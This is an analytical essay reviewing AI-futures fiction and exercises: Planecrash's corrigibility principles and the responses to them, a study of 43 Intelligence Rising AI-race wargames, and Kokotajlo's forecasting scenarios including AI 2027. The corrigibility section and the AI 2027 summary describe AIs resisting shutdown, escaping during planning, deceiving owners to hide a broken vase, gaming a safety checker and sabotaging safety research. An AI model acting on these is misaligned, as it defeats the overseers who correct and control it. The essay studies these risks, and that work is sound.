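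Anyone can check this argument without reading about Keltham, and it doesn't depend on dath ilan being a good place. But it assumes that the players already have some idea of the fair split. In the children's game, one player sometimes has to work harder to win the twelve jellychips. One reader worked through a case in which one child's effort is equivalent to losing three jellychips and the other's to losing one. The net gain is 12 − 4 = 8, so a split of 7 and 5 gives each child a net gain of 4. The children in the story suggest dividing in proportion to effort, which gives 9 and 3. An offer of 5 could therefore be fair, and a responder who overlooked the extra work would refuse it one time in seven.

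Yudkowsky's general answer is the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing the gains of a joint project. A long review of the story, titled *Planecrash*, lists four conditions and says that only this formula meets all of them. For example, people who always contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. The conditions narrow the argument about fairness a good deal, though people can still disagree about what each person contributed.

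Threats are a harder case. If a robber says "give me half your silk or I'll burn it all", Yudkowsky thinks the merchant should refuse outright, because giving in encourages robbers. He also wants people to be able to deter attacks by promising to retaliate. The reviewer asks how the Eisenhower administration could have shown the Soviet Union that its promise of massive nuclear retaliation over West Berlin was deterrence rather than a threat. If the Soviets took it for a threat, then under Yudkowsky's rule they should have ignored it. The story doesn't supply the mathematics that would separate the two, and as far as the reviewer can tell, nobody has worked it out.

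The rule also doesn't help someone who has no power to refuse. A commenter on *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* imagines Alice dividing the money while Bob has no way to punish her, and suggests that Alice may have to want fairness herself. People facing a much more powerful AI could be in Bob's position.

### Designing an AI that accepts correction

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, for instance by changing its goals or switching it off. Building such an AI is difficult because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI stays switched on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, had presented the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) at a workshop at a major AI conference. A reference entry, also called *Corrigibility*, adds that the aim is an AI with no reason to deceive its operators, rather than one that wants to but can't.

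In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and the top-rated comment said that many other people could have written it. When someone asked why he hadn't challenged them to do so, he replied in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he didn't believe in such tests, but would try one. He was spending an afternoon writing a tag of about 2,000 words in which dath ilan's secret AI project sets out design principles for a limited AI that could do a single job without destroying the world. Readers had about a day to write something better before he published it.

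*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces his list, which has fifteen principles and a sixteenth that the fictional designers don't trust themselves to use. They don't want to build the machine, which they call the Thing, but they are preparing in case they ever have to build it in a hurry.

The Thing should have a task with limits on time, space, knowledge and effort. An enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron will keep adding water until it floods the workshop, unless it is also told that a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron is as good as 99.99%. The Thing should also stop at the first adequate plan. A hard search for the best plan tends to find something extreme, and extreme conditions break things nobody was thinking about.

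Another principle is low impact, which means having few side effects beyond those of any ordinary way of doing the job. Yudkowsky admits this is much easier to name than to define. An AI that simply minimised its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, because survivors go on to change the world.

A drawback of myopia, or planning only over short periods, is that the planner can't tell whether its plan will do damage next year. The designers therefore add a separate component that answers this question with a yes or no. The planner never uses the answer to improve its plans, because it would then in effect be searching for plans that pass the check, and some of those would pass only because the check had missed something.

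Yudkowsky also wants the Thing to avoid modelling other minds in detail, partly because it might imagine a hostile superintelligence and give in to its blackmail. And he wouldn't give it humanity's true values even if he could. An AI that maximises what people care about most has to represent those things precisely, so a single flipped sign could make it minimise them.

The sixteenth principle is that the Thing should understand corrigibility in general and fill in whatever its designers forgot. This is close to what the reference entry calls the hard problem of corrigibility, which is to get an AI to accept that it may be flawed in ways it can't see and so let its programmers correct it. The designers think the idea is too deep to rely on in a hurry.

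Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote fifteen items in about forty minutes, and someone replied that this was the list to beat. He covered some of the same ground, but also proposed hidden tripwires, fast external watchdogs, and having AIs argue over each other's plans. His strangest suggestion was an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing and whose easiest way to do that is to finish its task. Another reader pointed out that a powerful AI might instead destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI.

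John Wentworth, another researcher, built a list around locality, the idea that the AI should neither affect nor think about anything outside a small region of space and time. Wentworth saw that these two demands conflict, because an AI can't avoid distant effects that it isn't allowed to think about. Wentworth proposed choosing tasks in which the conflict doesn't arise and otherwise having the AI stop and report an error. This is more cautious than the separate component in Yudkowsky's list, and probably less useful.

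Lauro Langosco wrote a list before reading anyone else's, and it also includes a bounded task, a short time horizon, adequate plans and no simulation of other minds. The overlap is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because the contributors had read the same things. Yudkowsky had already mentioned low impact, myopia and the ability to be shut down in the invitation, and Langosco called most of the items unoriginal.

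One engineer described the AI's surroundings rather than its motives: special hardware, code that the AI can neither read nor change, and simple circuits that cut the power if anything looks odd. People would review every plan and reject any they couldn't understand. Another reader objected that the AI has to do much of its thinking before anyone sees a plan. It might try to escape during that stage, because escaping would give it more computing power and information to plan with.

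Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied with an example instead of a list of properties. A cleaner breaks a valuable vase and could tell the owner, sweep up and say nothing, make a clumsy attempt to hide it, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner rates each of the first three lower than the one before, but rates the fourth highest because the deception works. Honesty and successful deception therefore both get good ratings, with badly rated behaviour in between. Christiano thinks this gap makes corrigibility a natural category that an AI might learn. He doesn't claim to know how to keep an AI on the right side of the gap, and when another reader asked whether it would still exist given the many options in the real world, he conceded that he couldn't define it formally.

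Christiano had predicted that the contest would come down to taste, and one reader who later compared the lists thought taste explained most of the difference between Yudkowsky's and those of Kulveit and Wentworth. Without an agreed way to score the lists, the exercise couldn't show who understood the problem best. But it produced objections and alternatives within days, and none of them depended on believing in dath ilan.

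Later researchers seem to have discussed the list more than they tested it. A survey of alignment research from November 2023 links to the invitation, and *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) explains his version in plainer language. Some of the ideas predate the story. The nearest current proposal comes from Max Harms of MIRI, who wants an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no values of its own. His proposal is much closer to the principle the fictional designers were afraid to use than to the fifteen they accepted. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, no AI company is working on the proposal.

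Readers may still learn something from the story that they wouldn't learn from the list. Its gods are superintelligent but can send their followers only brief, unclear messages, so a loyal priest has to work out how to let a god steer her. A commenter on the *Planecrash* review says that many readers get a feel for corrigibility this way before they reach the list, which seems plausible. But the priest is obedient because an author wrote her that way, so her example isn't evidence that anyone can train an AI to be like her.

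### Could a society work like dath ilan?

Dath ilan began as an April Fool's joke. According to the reference entry *dath ilan*, Yudkowsky claimed to be an average person from another world who had invented none of "his" ideas. In the later version, Yudkowsky is the median person there. Dath ilan's technology is no better than Earth's, but its people have a world government, rely heavily on prediction markets and hold an annual festival where they practise overthrowing the government.

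The people of dath ilan also coordinate on AI. In *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, Yudkowsky is fairly sure that its engineers could have made faster chips if the "serious people" had thought it a good idea. In the story, its people delay building a powerful AI because they don't want to lose even 1% of what the future could be worth. One commenter observed that holding back computing works only if everyone agrees to it. The story assumes this agreement, but on Earth each company or state has to worry that another won't hold back.

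Keltham claims, even more boldly, that if a tyranny ever took hold, everyone would wait for an obvious date, such as an eclipse or the end of the year, and rise up at the same moment. He is right that rebels who can't communicate need a date that everyone will think of. But each of them also has to be confident that enough others will turn up, and the tyrant can predict the date too. A yearly rehearsal might build that confidence, or it might help the tyrant identify whom to arrest. A reader can check the arithmetic behind the bargaining rule, but Yudkowsky supports this claim only by having Keltham assert it.

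Critics of dath ilan as an ideal can also point to its secrecy. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* reports that its people have hidden their own history at great expense, for reasons they keep secret, and that a group called Keepers deals with dangerous information. Citizens who don't know what earlier governments did have little basis for deciding whether to overthrow the present one. A real country would also have to find out whether such a group was trustworthy, which the authors can decide for themselves in the story.

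The best defence of dath ilan is that it works as a comparison. Its technology is at about Earth's level, so readers can consider how much of what goes wrong here comes from failing to act together. That is a good question, and some of the answers are useful on their own. Keltham explains, for example, that every project, company rule and regulation in dath ilan has one person responsible for it, which a real organisation could try now. But Yudkowsky changed the people as well as the institutions. If prediction markets and practice revolutions work in a world full of people like him, nobody can tell whether the institutions are the reason.

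The characters' competence raises a similar difficulty. The reviewer calls the story "competence porn" and notes that even Hell's officials are good at their jobs. Clever opponents make better scenes and let the authors show careful reasoning under pressure. But someone who reads a million words about such characters may come to expect similar competence from real governments and AI companies, where people also forget, panic and misread instructions.

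Kwa argued for glowfic and wanted people to extract its lessons into ordinary essays. Someone offered $300 for a popular essay of this kind. Admirers of Project Lawful objected that its lessons are "a package deal", which readers absorb only by watching characters try them and fail. The person offering the money later lost enthusiasm, partly because of a lack of evidence that glowfic had made anyone more rational.

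## Intelligence Rising: 43 games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Unlike *Project Lawful*, it has a facilitator. It grew out of an experiment in July 2017, when Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He acted out a future shaped by AI with two people there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game "did not end well".

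Avin then developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. For two years they ran it with hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they liked, and the facilitator told them what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Avin and his colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so they suggested that about one action in ten be something the player thought only 10% likely. One three-player game ended in 2035 with 17% unemployment, a population kept content by a universal basic income, and China about to build a small city on Mars. There was also an AGI, and insiders put the chance that it was safe at anywhere from 25% to 75%.

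Games this varied were hard to compare. In September 2019 the three met others, including Anders Sandberg, for a five-day workshop in Oxford and turned the role-play into a tabletop game with fixed teams and rules. They held a second workshop in February 2020. Then the pandemic began, and by April they were testing an online version with simpler technology and formal conditions for winning and losing. Groups began meeting in person again in 2022 but still used the online materials.

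### How a turn works

The four teams represent the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, describes a game of four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour. Each round covers two years in the story.

The teams first negotiate. Each then commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. At least one action must be public, but the other can be secret. The actions can be almost anything. For example, the US might offer more visas to AI researchers while China bribes engineers at American companies.

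Each team also assigns its researchers, again openly or in secret, to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Advances lead to products and capabilities that raise a team's scores, which cover soft power (influence over opinion and events), hard (military) power, cyber power and budget. Automated propaganda, for instance, adds a point of soft power.

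The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using the scores, some judgement and several six-sided dice. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success, so a team that rolls three dice and needs one success has a 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70% chance. New AI products also bring problems, such as disinformation, which lower a shared score for global stability unless someone deals with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

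The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services. The facilitator judges how safe a team's system is likely to be, partly from the safety research behind it, and a dice roll then decides whether it is safe. If several teams finish in the same round, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. So if two teams each have a 70% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both systems are safe is only 49% (0.7 × 0.7).

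A team wins by safely building transformative AI or by holding a three-point lead in one of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or a team builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

### How three facilitators remembered 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games run from September 2020 to July 2024, which took nearly 200 hours. It draws on what the three facilitators remembered. Avin had run 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had run none, asked each facilitator to list, separately, what policymakers should know, which behaviour kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. He then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups.

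The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the games and wrote client reports for about a quarter, so at least about a third of the games had neither. The study therefore mostly uses words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The facilitators had also shared lessons with each other for years, so a pattern that all three remember is weaker evidence than three independent observations.

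The players were also unrepresentative. The five largest games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Most other games had 8 to 12 players from an existing group, such as a university course, a think tank or, in four cases, an AI company. Most groups came to the game through word of mouth. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This made them better informed than the public, but many probably already had similar ideas about how an AI race goes.

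Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit all this, including that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Unlike most game designers, they also list the relevant rules beside nearly every pattern they report, so readers can ask how much of each pattern came from the players rather than the rules.

### Racing, and picking sides

Players raced in most games, which is unsurprising because the designers built the game to simulate a race. According to the players' slides, a team has to assign all its researchers every round. It can put them on safety or products, or use one of its actions to negotiate a pause, but steady progress is the default. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless treated the racing as a finding, reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

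Although the facilitator introduced China and its technology company as separate teams, their players often spent most of the game planning together at one table. Players running American companies also tended to side with their government, but they wanted favours in return and deceived it much more often. No rule required any of this behaviour. It reflected what the players believed about the two countries, and some other people in their position would probably have done the same.

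We probably can't learn much about China from these games. Most players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that they were more comfortable playing Western roles. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore. The choice of teams also suggests national alliances to players, since each government has exactly one company from its own country. Avin and colleagues saw a wider range of stable coalitions in the earliest structured games, including some between governments, but they had played only a few by then, so this may not mean much. A version with two rival companies in each country would test national loyalty better.

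The facilitators also found that China could nationalise its AI company much more easily than the United States could, largely because of their own rulings. When the American team tried it, the facilitators might require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawyers. These rulings are reasonable, because an American president would face both obstacles, but they rest on what the facilitators know about American politics.

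The facilitators' ruling made nationalisation easier for China, so the Chinese side had less trouble coordinating. The facilitators judged it more successful at working towards safe AI, and they recommend that governments explore nationalisation early, with safeguards, to avoid improvising it later. There may be good arguments for this, but the apparent Chinese advantage is weak support for it because the facilitators created much of that advantage themselves.

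Elections work in a similar way. The US team faces one every second round, decided by a dice roll that is adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. The Chinese team never faces one, which makes it easier for China to be, in the study's words, "more responsible and predictable". The facilitators also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually disruptive and tended to end badly for the world. How badly depended on how someone chose to play the new president, and the facilitators concede that even American players were poor at switching between parties. This seems to be mainly evidence of what young, well-educated players expect from Republicans. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". He may well have been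 right about American politics, but people could form that opinion from the news without playing the game.

### Theft, broken promises and bad losers

Theft was among the most common events in the 43 games. Players stole the weights of AI models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) or the methods used to build them. They often did this secretly near the end of a game, and a team that had led for hours would discover that a rival now had its work.

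The rules encourage theft. Every team has a score for cyber power and can take one secret action a round, and secret actions have limited uses. Dice decide whether a theft succeeds, even when two teams combine their defences, so the success rate means little. The players' motives are more believable, because stealing a model is much cheaper than building one outside the game too. Executives who had lost everything to theft in a game might reasonably ask their company's security staff how hard the real theft would be.

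Agreements to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly were rare, and players often broke them. The facilitator would ask each party privately whether it was complying or cheating, and made cheating easier if the treaty had weak inspections. Usually at least one party cheated. A treaty among four teams fails if any one of them cheats, so if each team independently keeps its word 80% of the time, all four will do so only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Most treaties could therefore fail even if most players were honest. The private question may also have given some players the idea of cheating.

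The facilitators worry most about "bad losers", their term for losing sides that attack the leader to stop it from finishing. This happened in quite a few games, usually through hacking but sometimes with troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computer chips led China to move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. This slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

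Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum", although one side's loss isn't always another's gain, because all the teams can lose together. A team that is about to be beaten therefore has nothing to lose by starting a war. If stability falls to zero, everyone loses, which is no worse for that team than losing alone. But a real president who had fallen behind in AI would have every reason to prefer that to a nuclear war, because the country's people would still be alive.

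The facilitators reply that a government might believe a rival with transformative AI could dominate it forever. Losing the race would then look like the end of the state, and leaders have gone to war over smaller threats. If leaders do come to believe this, the game's scoring is more realistic than it first appears, and it makes sense to agree in advance, as the facilitators propose, that whoever builds the technology will leave other countries their independence. But the argument depends on what leaders would believe, and the games can't settle that because their players had a losing score to worry about.

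### Why nobody waits at the end

In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many players were worried about AI risk outside the game, and some had spent the afternoon lecturing the other teams about safety.

Some people who understand the danger would probably still gamble with it, but players' choices in the game aren't clear evidence of this. A rival might be about to deploy something less safe, and a player who had promised to act like a chief executive might think a chief executive would go ahead. Worried players might even be more inclined than others to portray executives as reckless, because that is what they fear.

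But teams also make this choice at the end of a game lasting four or five hours. Deploying is the main way to win, and rolling the dice gives everyone an ending. A team that waits may not get a later round in which to benefit from waiting, and it has to tell a room full of people that they won't find out what happens. None of this applies to a real company, which would still exist the following year.

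The study contains some evidence for this less gloomy explanation. In some games, players agreed to pause before anyone reached transformative AI, and this often led to better results. So they were capable of restraint while they still had time to benefit from it. The facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic", which is an opinion about the real world rather than an observation from the games. The temptation was also smaller at that stage, so the comparison doesn't prove that the approaching end of the game was to blame. Facilitators could test this by continuing for a few rounds after deployment, without telling players how many. If still nobody delayed, the finding would be much more worrying.

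Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that humanity's survival usually depended on the safety dice roll, "something that we should all find unacceptable". The roll is a fair way to express their uncertainty about whether alignment will work. But the designers chose to use dice, and different facilitators judged the safety of a system differently, so the number of disasters in the games isn't evidence of how hard it is to make a real AI safe.

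### Governments with one action a year

Governments in the game dealt with problems after they had appeared, and some players were still working on disinformation while companies were automating whole industries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that public policy will keep falling behind unless states regulate the pace of AI or learn to anticipate it.

The designers say openly that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Each government also gets only two actions for every two years of game time, to cover AI, the economy, the armed forces and, in America, re-election. Real governments are slow, but they can do more than that. The designers set the limit to make attention scarce, which is a sensible aim for an exercise that has to finish within a day.

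The facilitators found that people playing governments struggled to invent effective regulations, and they took this as a reason for real governments to consult outside experts early. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which drew on published research about governing AI, but they left games that used it out of the study. Comparing those games with the earlier ones could help show why governments fell behind. If governments kept up once they had a list of sensible policies, then the problem in the earlier games was that players didn't know what to try, which is fairly easy to fix. If they still fell behind, the limit on actions or the speed of the technology would be a likelier cause.

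### A pace chosen for effect

When the designers drew up the technology tree in 2019 and 2020, they made progress faster than they expected it to be. Avin and colleagues gave several reasons. Role-play works best with large, uncertain changes. If transformative AI came within decades, decision-makers would need to be ready. A slower game would have to portray the politics of 2050 or 2100, which nobody could do realistically. A fast timeline also made for "a more engaging and dramatic setting". They considered the fast timeline a bias and said they warned players about it at the end of every game.

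Looking back in 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues added that they had wanted players to think progress might be faster than expected. They hadn't meant to persuade anyone that the game's dates were accurate. But "to our chagrin", the game's exaggerated pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates.

This is an unusually clear case of narrative convenience producing a better answer than sincere judgement. The designers had chosen a speed for AI progress partly for its effect on an audience, and AI progress happened to move in that direction. They didn't learn anything about that speed by running the game. If progress had stalled in 2021, the same choice would have left several hundred people with an inflated idea of what was coming.

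According to the study, experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress during these years. When nearly everyone's best guess is too slow, anyone who deliberately assumes faster progress will look wise. So designers shouldn't automatically build a game on their best guess, especially where experts disagree widely. Running one game at the expected pace and another at twice that would prepare players for both, and would show which of their decisions depended on the pace.

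The designers are judging their own work when they describe the tree as a surprisingly reasonable approximation, and they don't score it advance by advance. Only its lower levels could be compared with events up to 2024. The thefts, attacks and dice rolls that make up the most dramatic findings mostly come at later levels that nobody had reached, so getting the early pace right doesn't make the games' endings more likely.

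Another simplification, keeping the cast small, worked less well. The designers gave the companies' roles to giants such as Alphabet and Tencent and treated start-ups as outside shocks, but young companies such as OpenAI produced many of the leading systems. The designers had included Microsoft as a team largely because of its investment in OpenAI, and they didn't foresee how important OpenAI would become, or the rise of firms that give their models away. By 2025, Axios reported, a typical game had teams such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

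The designers defend the small cast by pointing to their free-form games, where they tried adding teams that had no advanced AI research and no power to regulate it. These teams rarely made much difference, but the facilitator decided how much difference they made. At least one player disagreed with the line-up. In *agi development role playing game*, a home-made version inspired by Intelligence Rising, the AI alignment community has its own team.

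### The facilitators change their minds

The three people who had spent the most time in this invented world write that their concern about a real AI race, and particularly a war over AI, has "grown significantly". They now think it essential to have agreements that protect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. They have also become less confident that information and lobbying will change how companies and governments behave, and more interested in changing their incentives.

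The facilitators' most surprising change was that, over the years, they became "more accepting" of the idea of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western countries could keep their autonomy. They describe themselves as researchers in Britain and the United States who are strongly committed to Western values, but they would regard that outcome as far better than a global catastrophe.

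Part of this is a value judgement that people can make without playing a game. Someone who is sure that the choice is between a Chinese victory with guarantees and the end of civilisation should prefer the victory, and could have said so in 2017. Acting it out many times may have made the facilitators take seriously a comparison they had previously avoided. That is a real benefit of role-play, similar to that of Shell's three-miracles scenario.

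The rest consists of factual beliefs that China would be careful with AI, that it would honour such an agreement, and that the alternative is likely to be war. The games are poor evidence for these beliefs. The facilitators saw a careful China because players, most of them Western and many worried about AI safety, chose to play it that way. They saw China coordinate well under rulings that made coordination easier for it, and they saw wars that a losing team had little reason to avoid. They recognise part of the difficulty. They ask what would stop a country from breaking its promise once it had the technology, and can't find a good answer.

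It is hard to say how much of this came from the games. The same years brought ChatGPT, a much wider public debate about AI risk and worsening relations between the US and China, and all three facilitators also studied AI for a living. But they credit their experience of the game, and this is plausible, because anyone who watches a runner-up attack in game after game will find it easier to imagine another attack. Although the facilitators were well informed and careful, they still seem to have learned partly from a fictional world whose rules they had written.

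### What happens to the players

The facilitators also believe that players leave more open to the idea of transformative AI, less sure of their own predictions and more aware of security and computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make clear that these are impressions from conversations during and just after the games. Players are likely to speak politely about a game when they have just spent an afternoon with its designer, which may bias these impressions.

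Better evidence should exist, because CSER says that participants complete surveys before and after playing, and that papers using them will appear "shortly". A preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) lists a forthcoming study of the participants by Lara Mani, who helped develop the online game, and others. The published version said results would follow "in due course". The results don't seem to have appeared by December 2026.

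Even a large change in the surveys might show only that the game had achieved one of its stated aims, which is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. It would not show that players judged those risks more accurately. To test that, researchers would need to ask players for predictions that could later be checked, and compare them with predictions from similar people who had spent the afternoon reading or talking instead. Experiments on role-play in other fields have made comparisons of this kind.

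A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs the game. Its income rose from about £232,000 in the year to April 2024 to £306,000 a year later, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY*. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed, and that players of the online game tended to lose focus and answer their emails. He hoped to bring the game to members of the Trump administration, to help them realise that developing AI responsibly takes some coordination. Other groups, including the AI Futures Project, also run AI games, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have asked other teams to share what they find. If players also refused to wait in games with different rules, it would be much harder to attribute that refusal to Intelligence Rising's scoring.

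## AI 2027 and its 2021 predecessor: stories checked against events

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a scenario that describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in enough detail for readers to check it against events. His team has since checked the longer sequel, *AI 2027*, in a similar way. Nobody can do this with Orion's Arm, and the designers of Intelligence Rising checked their technology tree only loosely.

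### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the story for a two-day workshop on "vignettes", short future histories focused on AI. His announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), asked people to write a plausible history, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, revise their own and repeat. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A participant who receives such an objection has to come up with an answer, but also decides whether the revised story has answered it.

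For his own story, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. Each year has to follow from the one before, so the author can't jump straight to an ending. But a mistake about 2023 becomes a premise of 2024. His standard was that he knew of no similarly detailed history that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, because any history that detailed is very unlikely.

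He meant to continue until the world reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but he published only the years up to 2026 and later said he had "chickened out" of the rest. About a year after publishing the story, he joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

### Scoring the first story

In 2025 a reader picked out 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 and marked each one.

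| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The evaluation's own totals give 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, which doesn't match its yearly figures.)

More than half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for a story its author never expected to come true in detail. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected if errors build up. The evaluator thought the technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

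The marks are rough, though. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was working with Kokotajlo by then. Someone also had to decide what counted as a prediction. "The hype is building" counted as one for 2022, though it wasn't hard to get right. The evaluator listed the claim that the hype would start to fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but another reader thought it was completely correct.

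Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 story with Clara Collier in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He wrote that by 2025 bigger models would no longer be exciting, and that companies would instead make models run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of various designs. This is close to today's reasoning models and teams of agents. He made 2026 the year of the AI assistant, which he and Collier both thought was right. He also foresaw the fight over American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he put it in 2024 and it came in 2022.

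Kokotajlo's largest miss was propaganda. In the story, AI-written persuasion and AI censorship grow so much that by 2026 rival ideological groups have separate internets, each with its own technology. He now says he was probably wrong, although he notes that anyone running a successful influence campaign would keep quiet about it. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating speech in favour of the left, and he had assumed that they would continue and their opponents would leave, but the practice went out of fashion.

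He also expected companies to turn language models into agents by training them on games such as *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He imagined assistants that would play video games with their users. He says he should have done a rough calculation first, because processing the images is expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

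Most of the successful predictions came from asking what the obvious next step was for an existing technology. If a model can predict text, someone will train it to chat, then to write notes to itself while it works, then to check the work of other copies. Kokotajlo says he reasoned this way and was lucky with the exact years. The propaganda story depended much more on how companies, parties and voters would react. The export controls are a clear exception to this pattern.

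None of those successes required a story, since a list of trends and next steps would have done as well. But Kokotajlo credits the narrative with making him consider what chatbots would say when people asked whether they had feelings. He says he thought of the question only when he reached the part of the story where chatbots had millions of users. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that customers would then push the chatbots towards more interesting answers. The first guess was right. He calls the second partly right, because companies such as Anthropic did move away from flat denials, but apparently more out of conviction than because of the market.

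This is the benefit that van der Heijden claimed for scenarios at Shell, and a specific example with a date is better evidence than a general testimonial, though it is still the author's own account. A fairer test of the method would also grade the other vignettes from the workshop. If twenty people write detailed futures, one will probably look prophetic, and people will still be reading that one five years later. Kokotajlo's foresight may well be real, but we can't tell from one famous story how much of its success came from writing it as a story.

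### How the team wrote the sequel

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the years he had skipped. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April 2025. Lifland had written a first draft in early 2024, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on later ones, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team again wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

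*AI 2027* starts in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2027 its models are close to automating all coding, and China steals one of them. The models then improve themselves and become superintelligent by the end of the year. They also become misaligned, and researchers find evidence that they are sabotaging safety work. Someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

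The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep racing. OpenBrain's AI makes sure its successor shares its goals, companies and governments let it make more and more decisions, and it reaches a sham peace with China's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

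The team wrote the race ending first and considers it more likely. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team added the second ending to show what success would require, and because it worried that a single ending would make it look too confident. The team tried for a while to write a version in which solving alignment took much longer than two or three months and things still went well, but couldn't find a political path to that delay that seemed realistic enough.

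That failure may be the second ending's most useful result. Like Shell's planners with their three miracles, Kokotajlo's team learned how much a hopeful outcome depended on something they couldn't count on, in this case alignment being easy enough for a company to solve in one season. Kokotajlo had warned the organisers of the 2045 contest that writers would quietly make alignment easy. His team did something similar, but told readers that the slowdown ending needed luck.

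### Which details the authors believed

*AI 2027* contains hundreds of specific claims, and the authors did not believe them all equally. Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely answers to the biggest questions, such as how fast AI improves, whether it is misaligned and how involved the government gets. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalls thinking the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

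Even the rule "pick the likeliest event" causes trouble. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something really extraordinary happens. In any given month the likeliest event is that nothing does, so an author following the rule would write a story with no extraordinary events at all. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%.

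A story with no strange events would therefore be less typical of real futures than a story with one. The authors included a few surprises for this reason, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more. But any particular surprise is easy for critics to attack.

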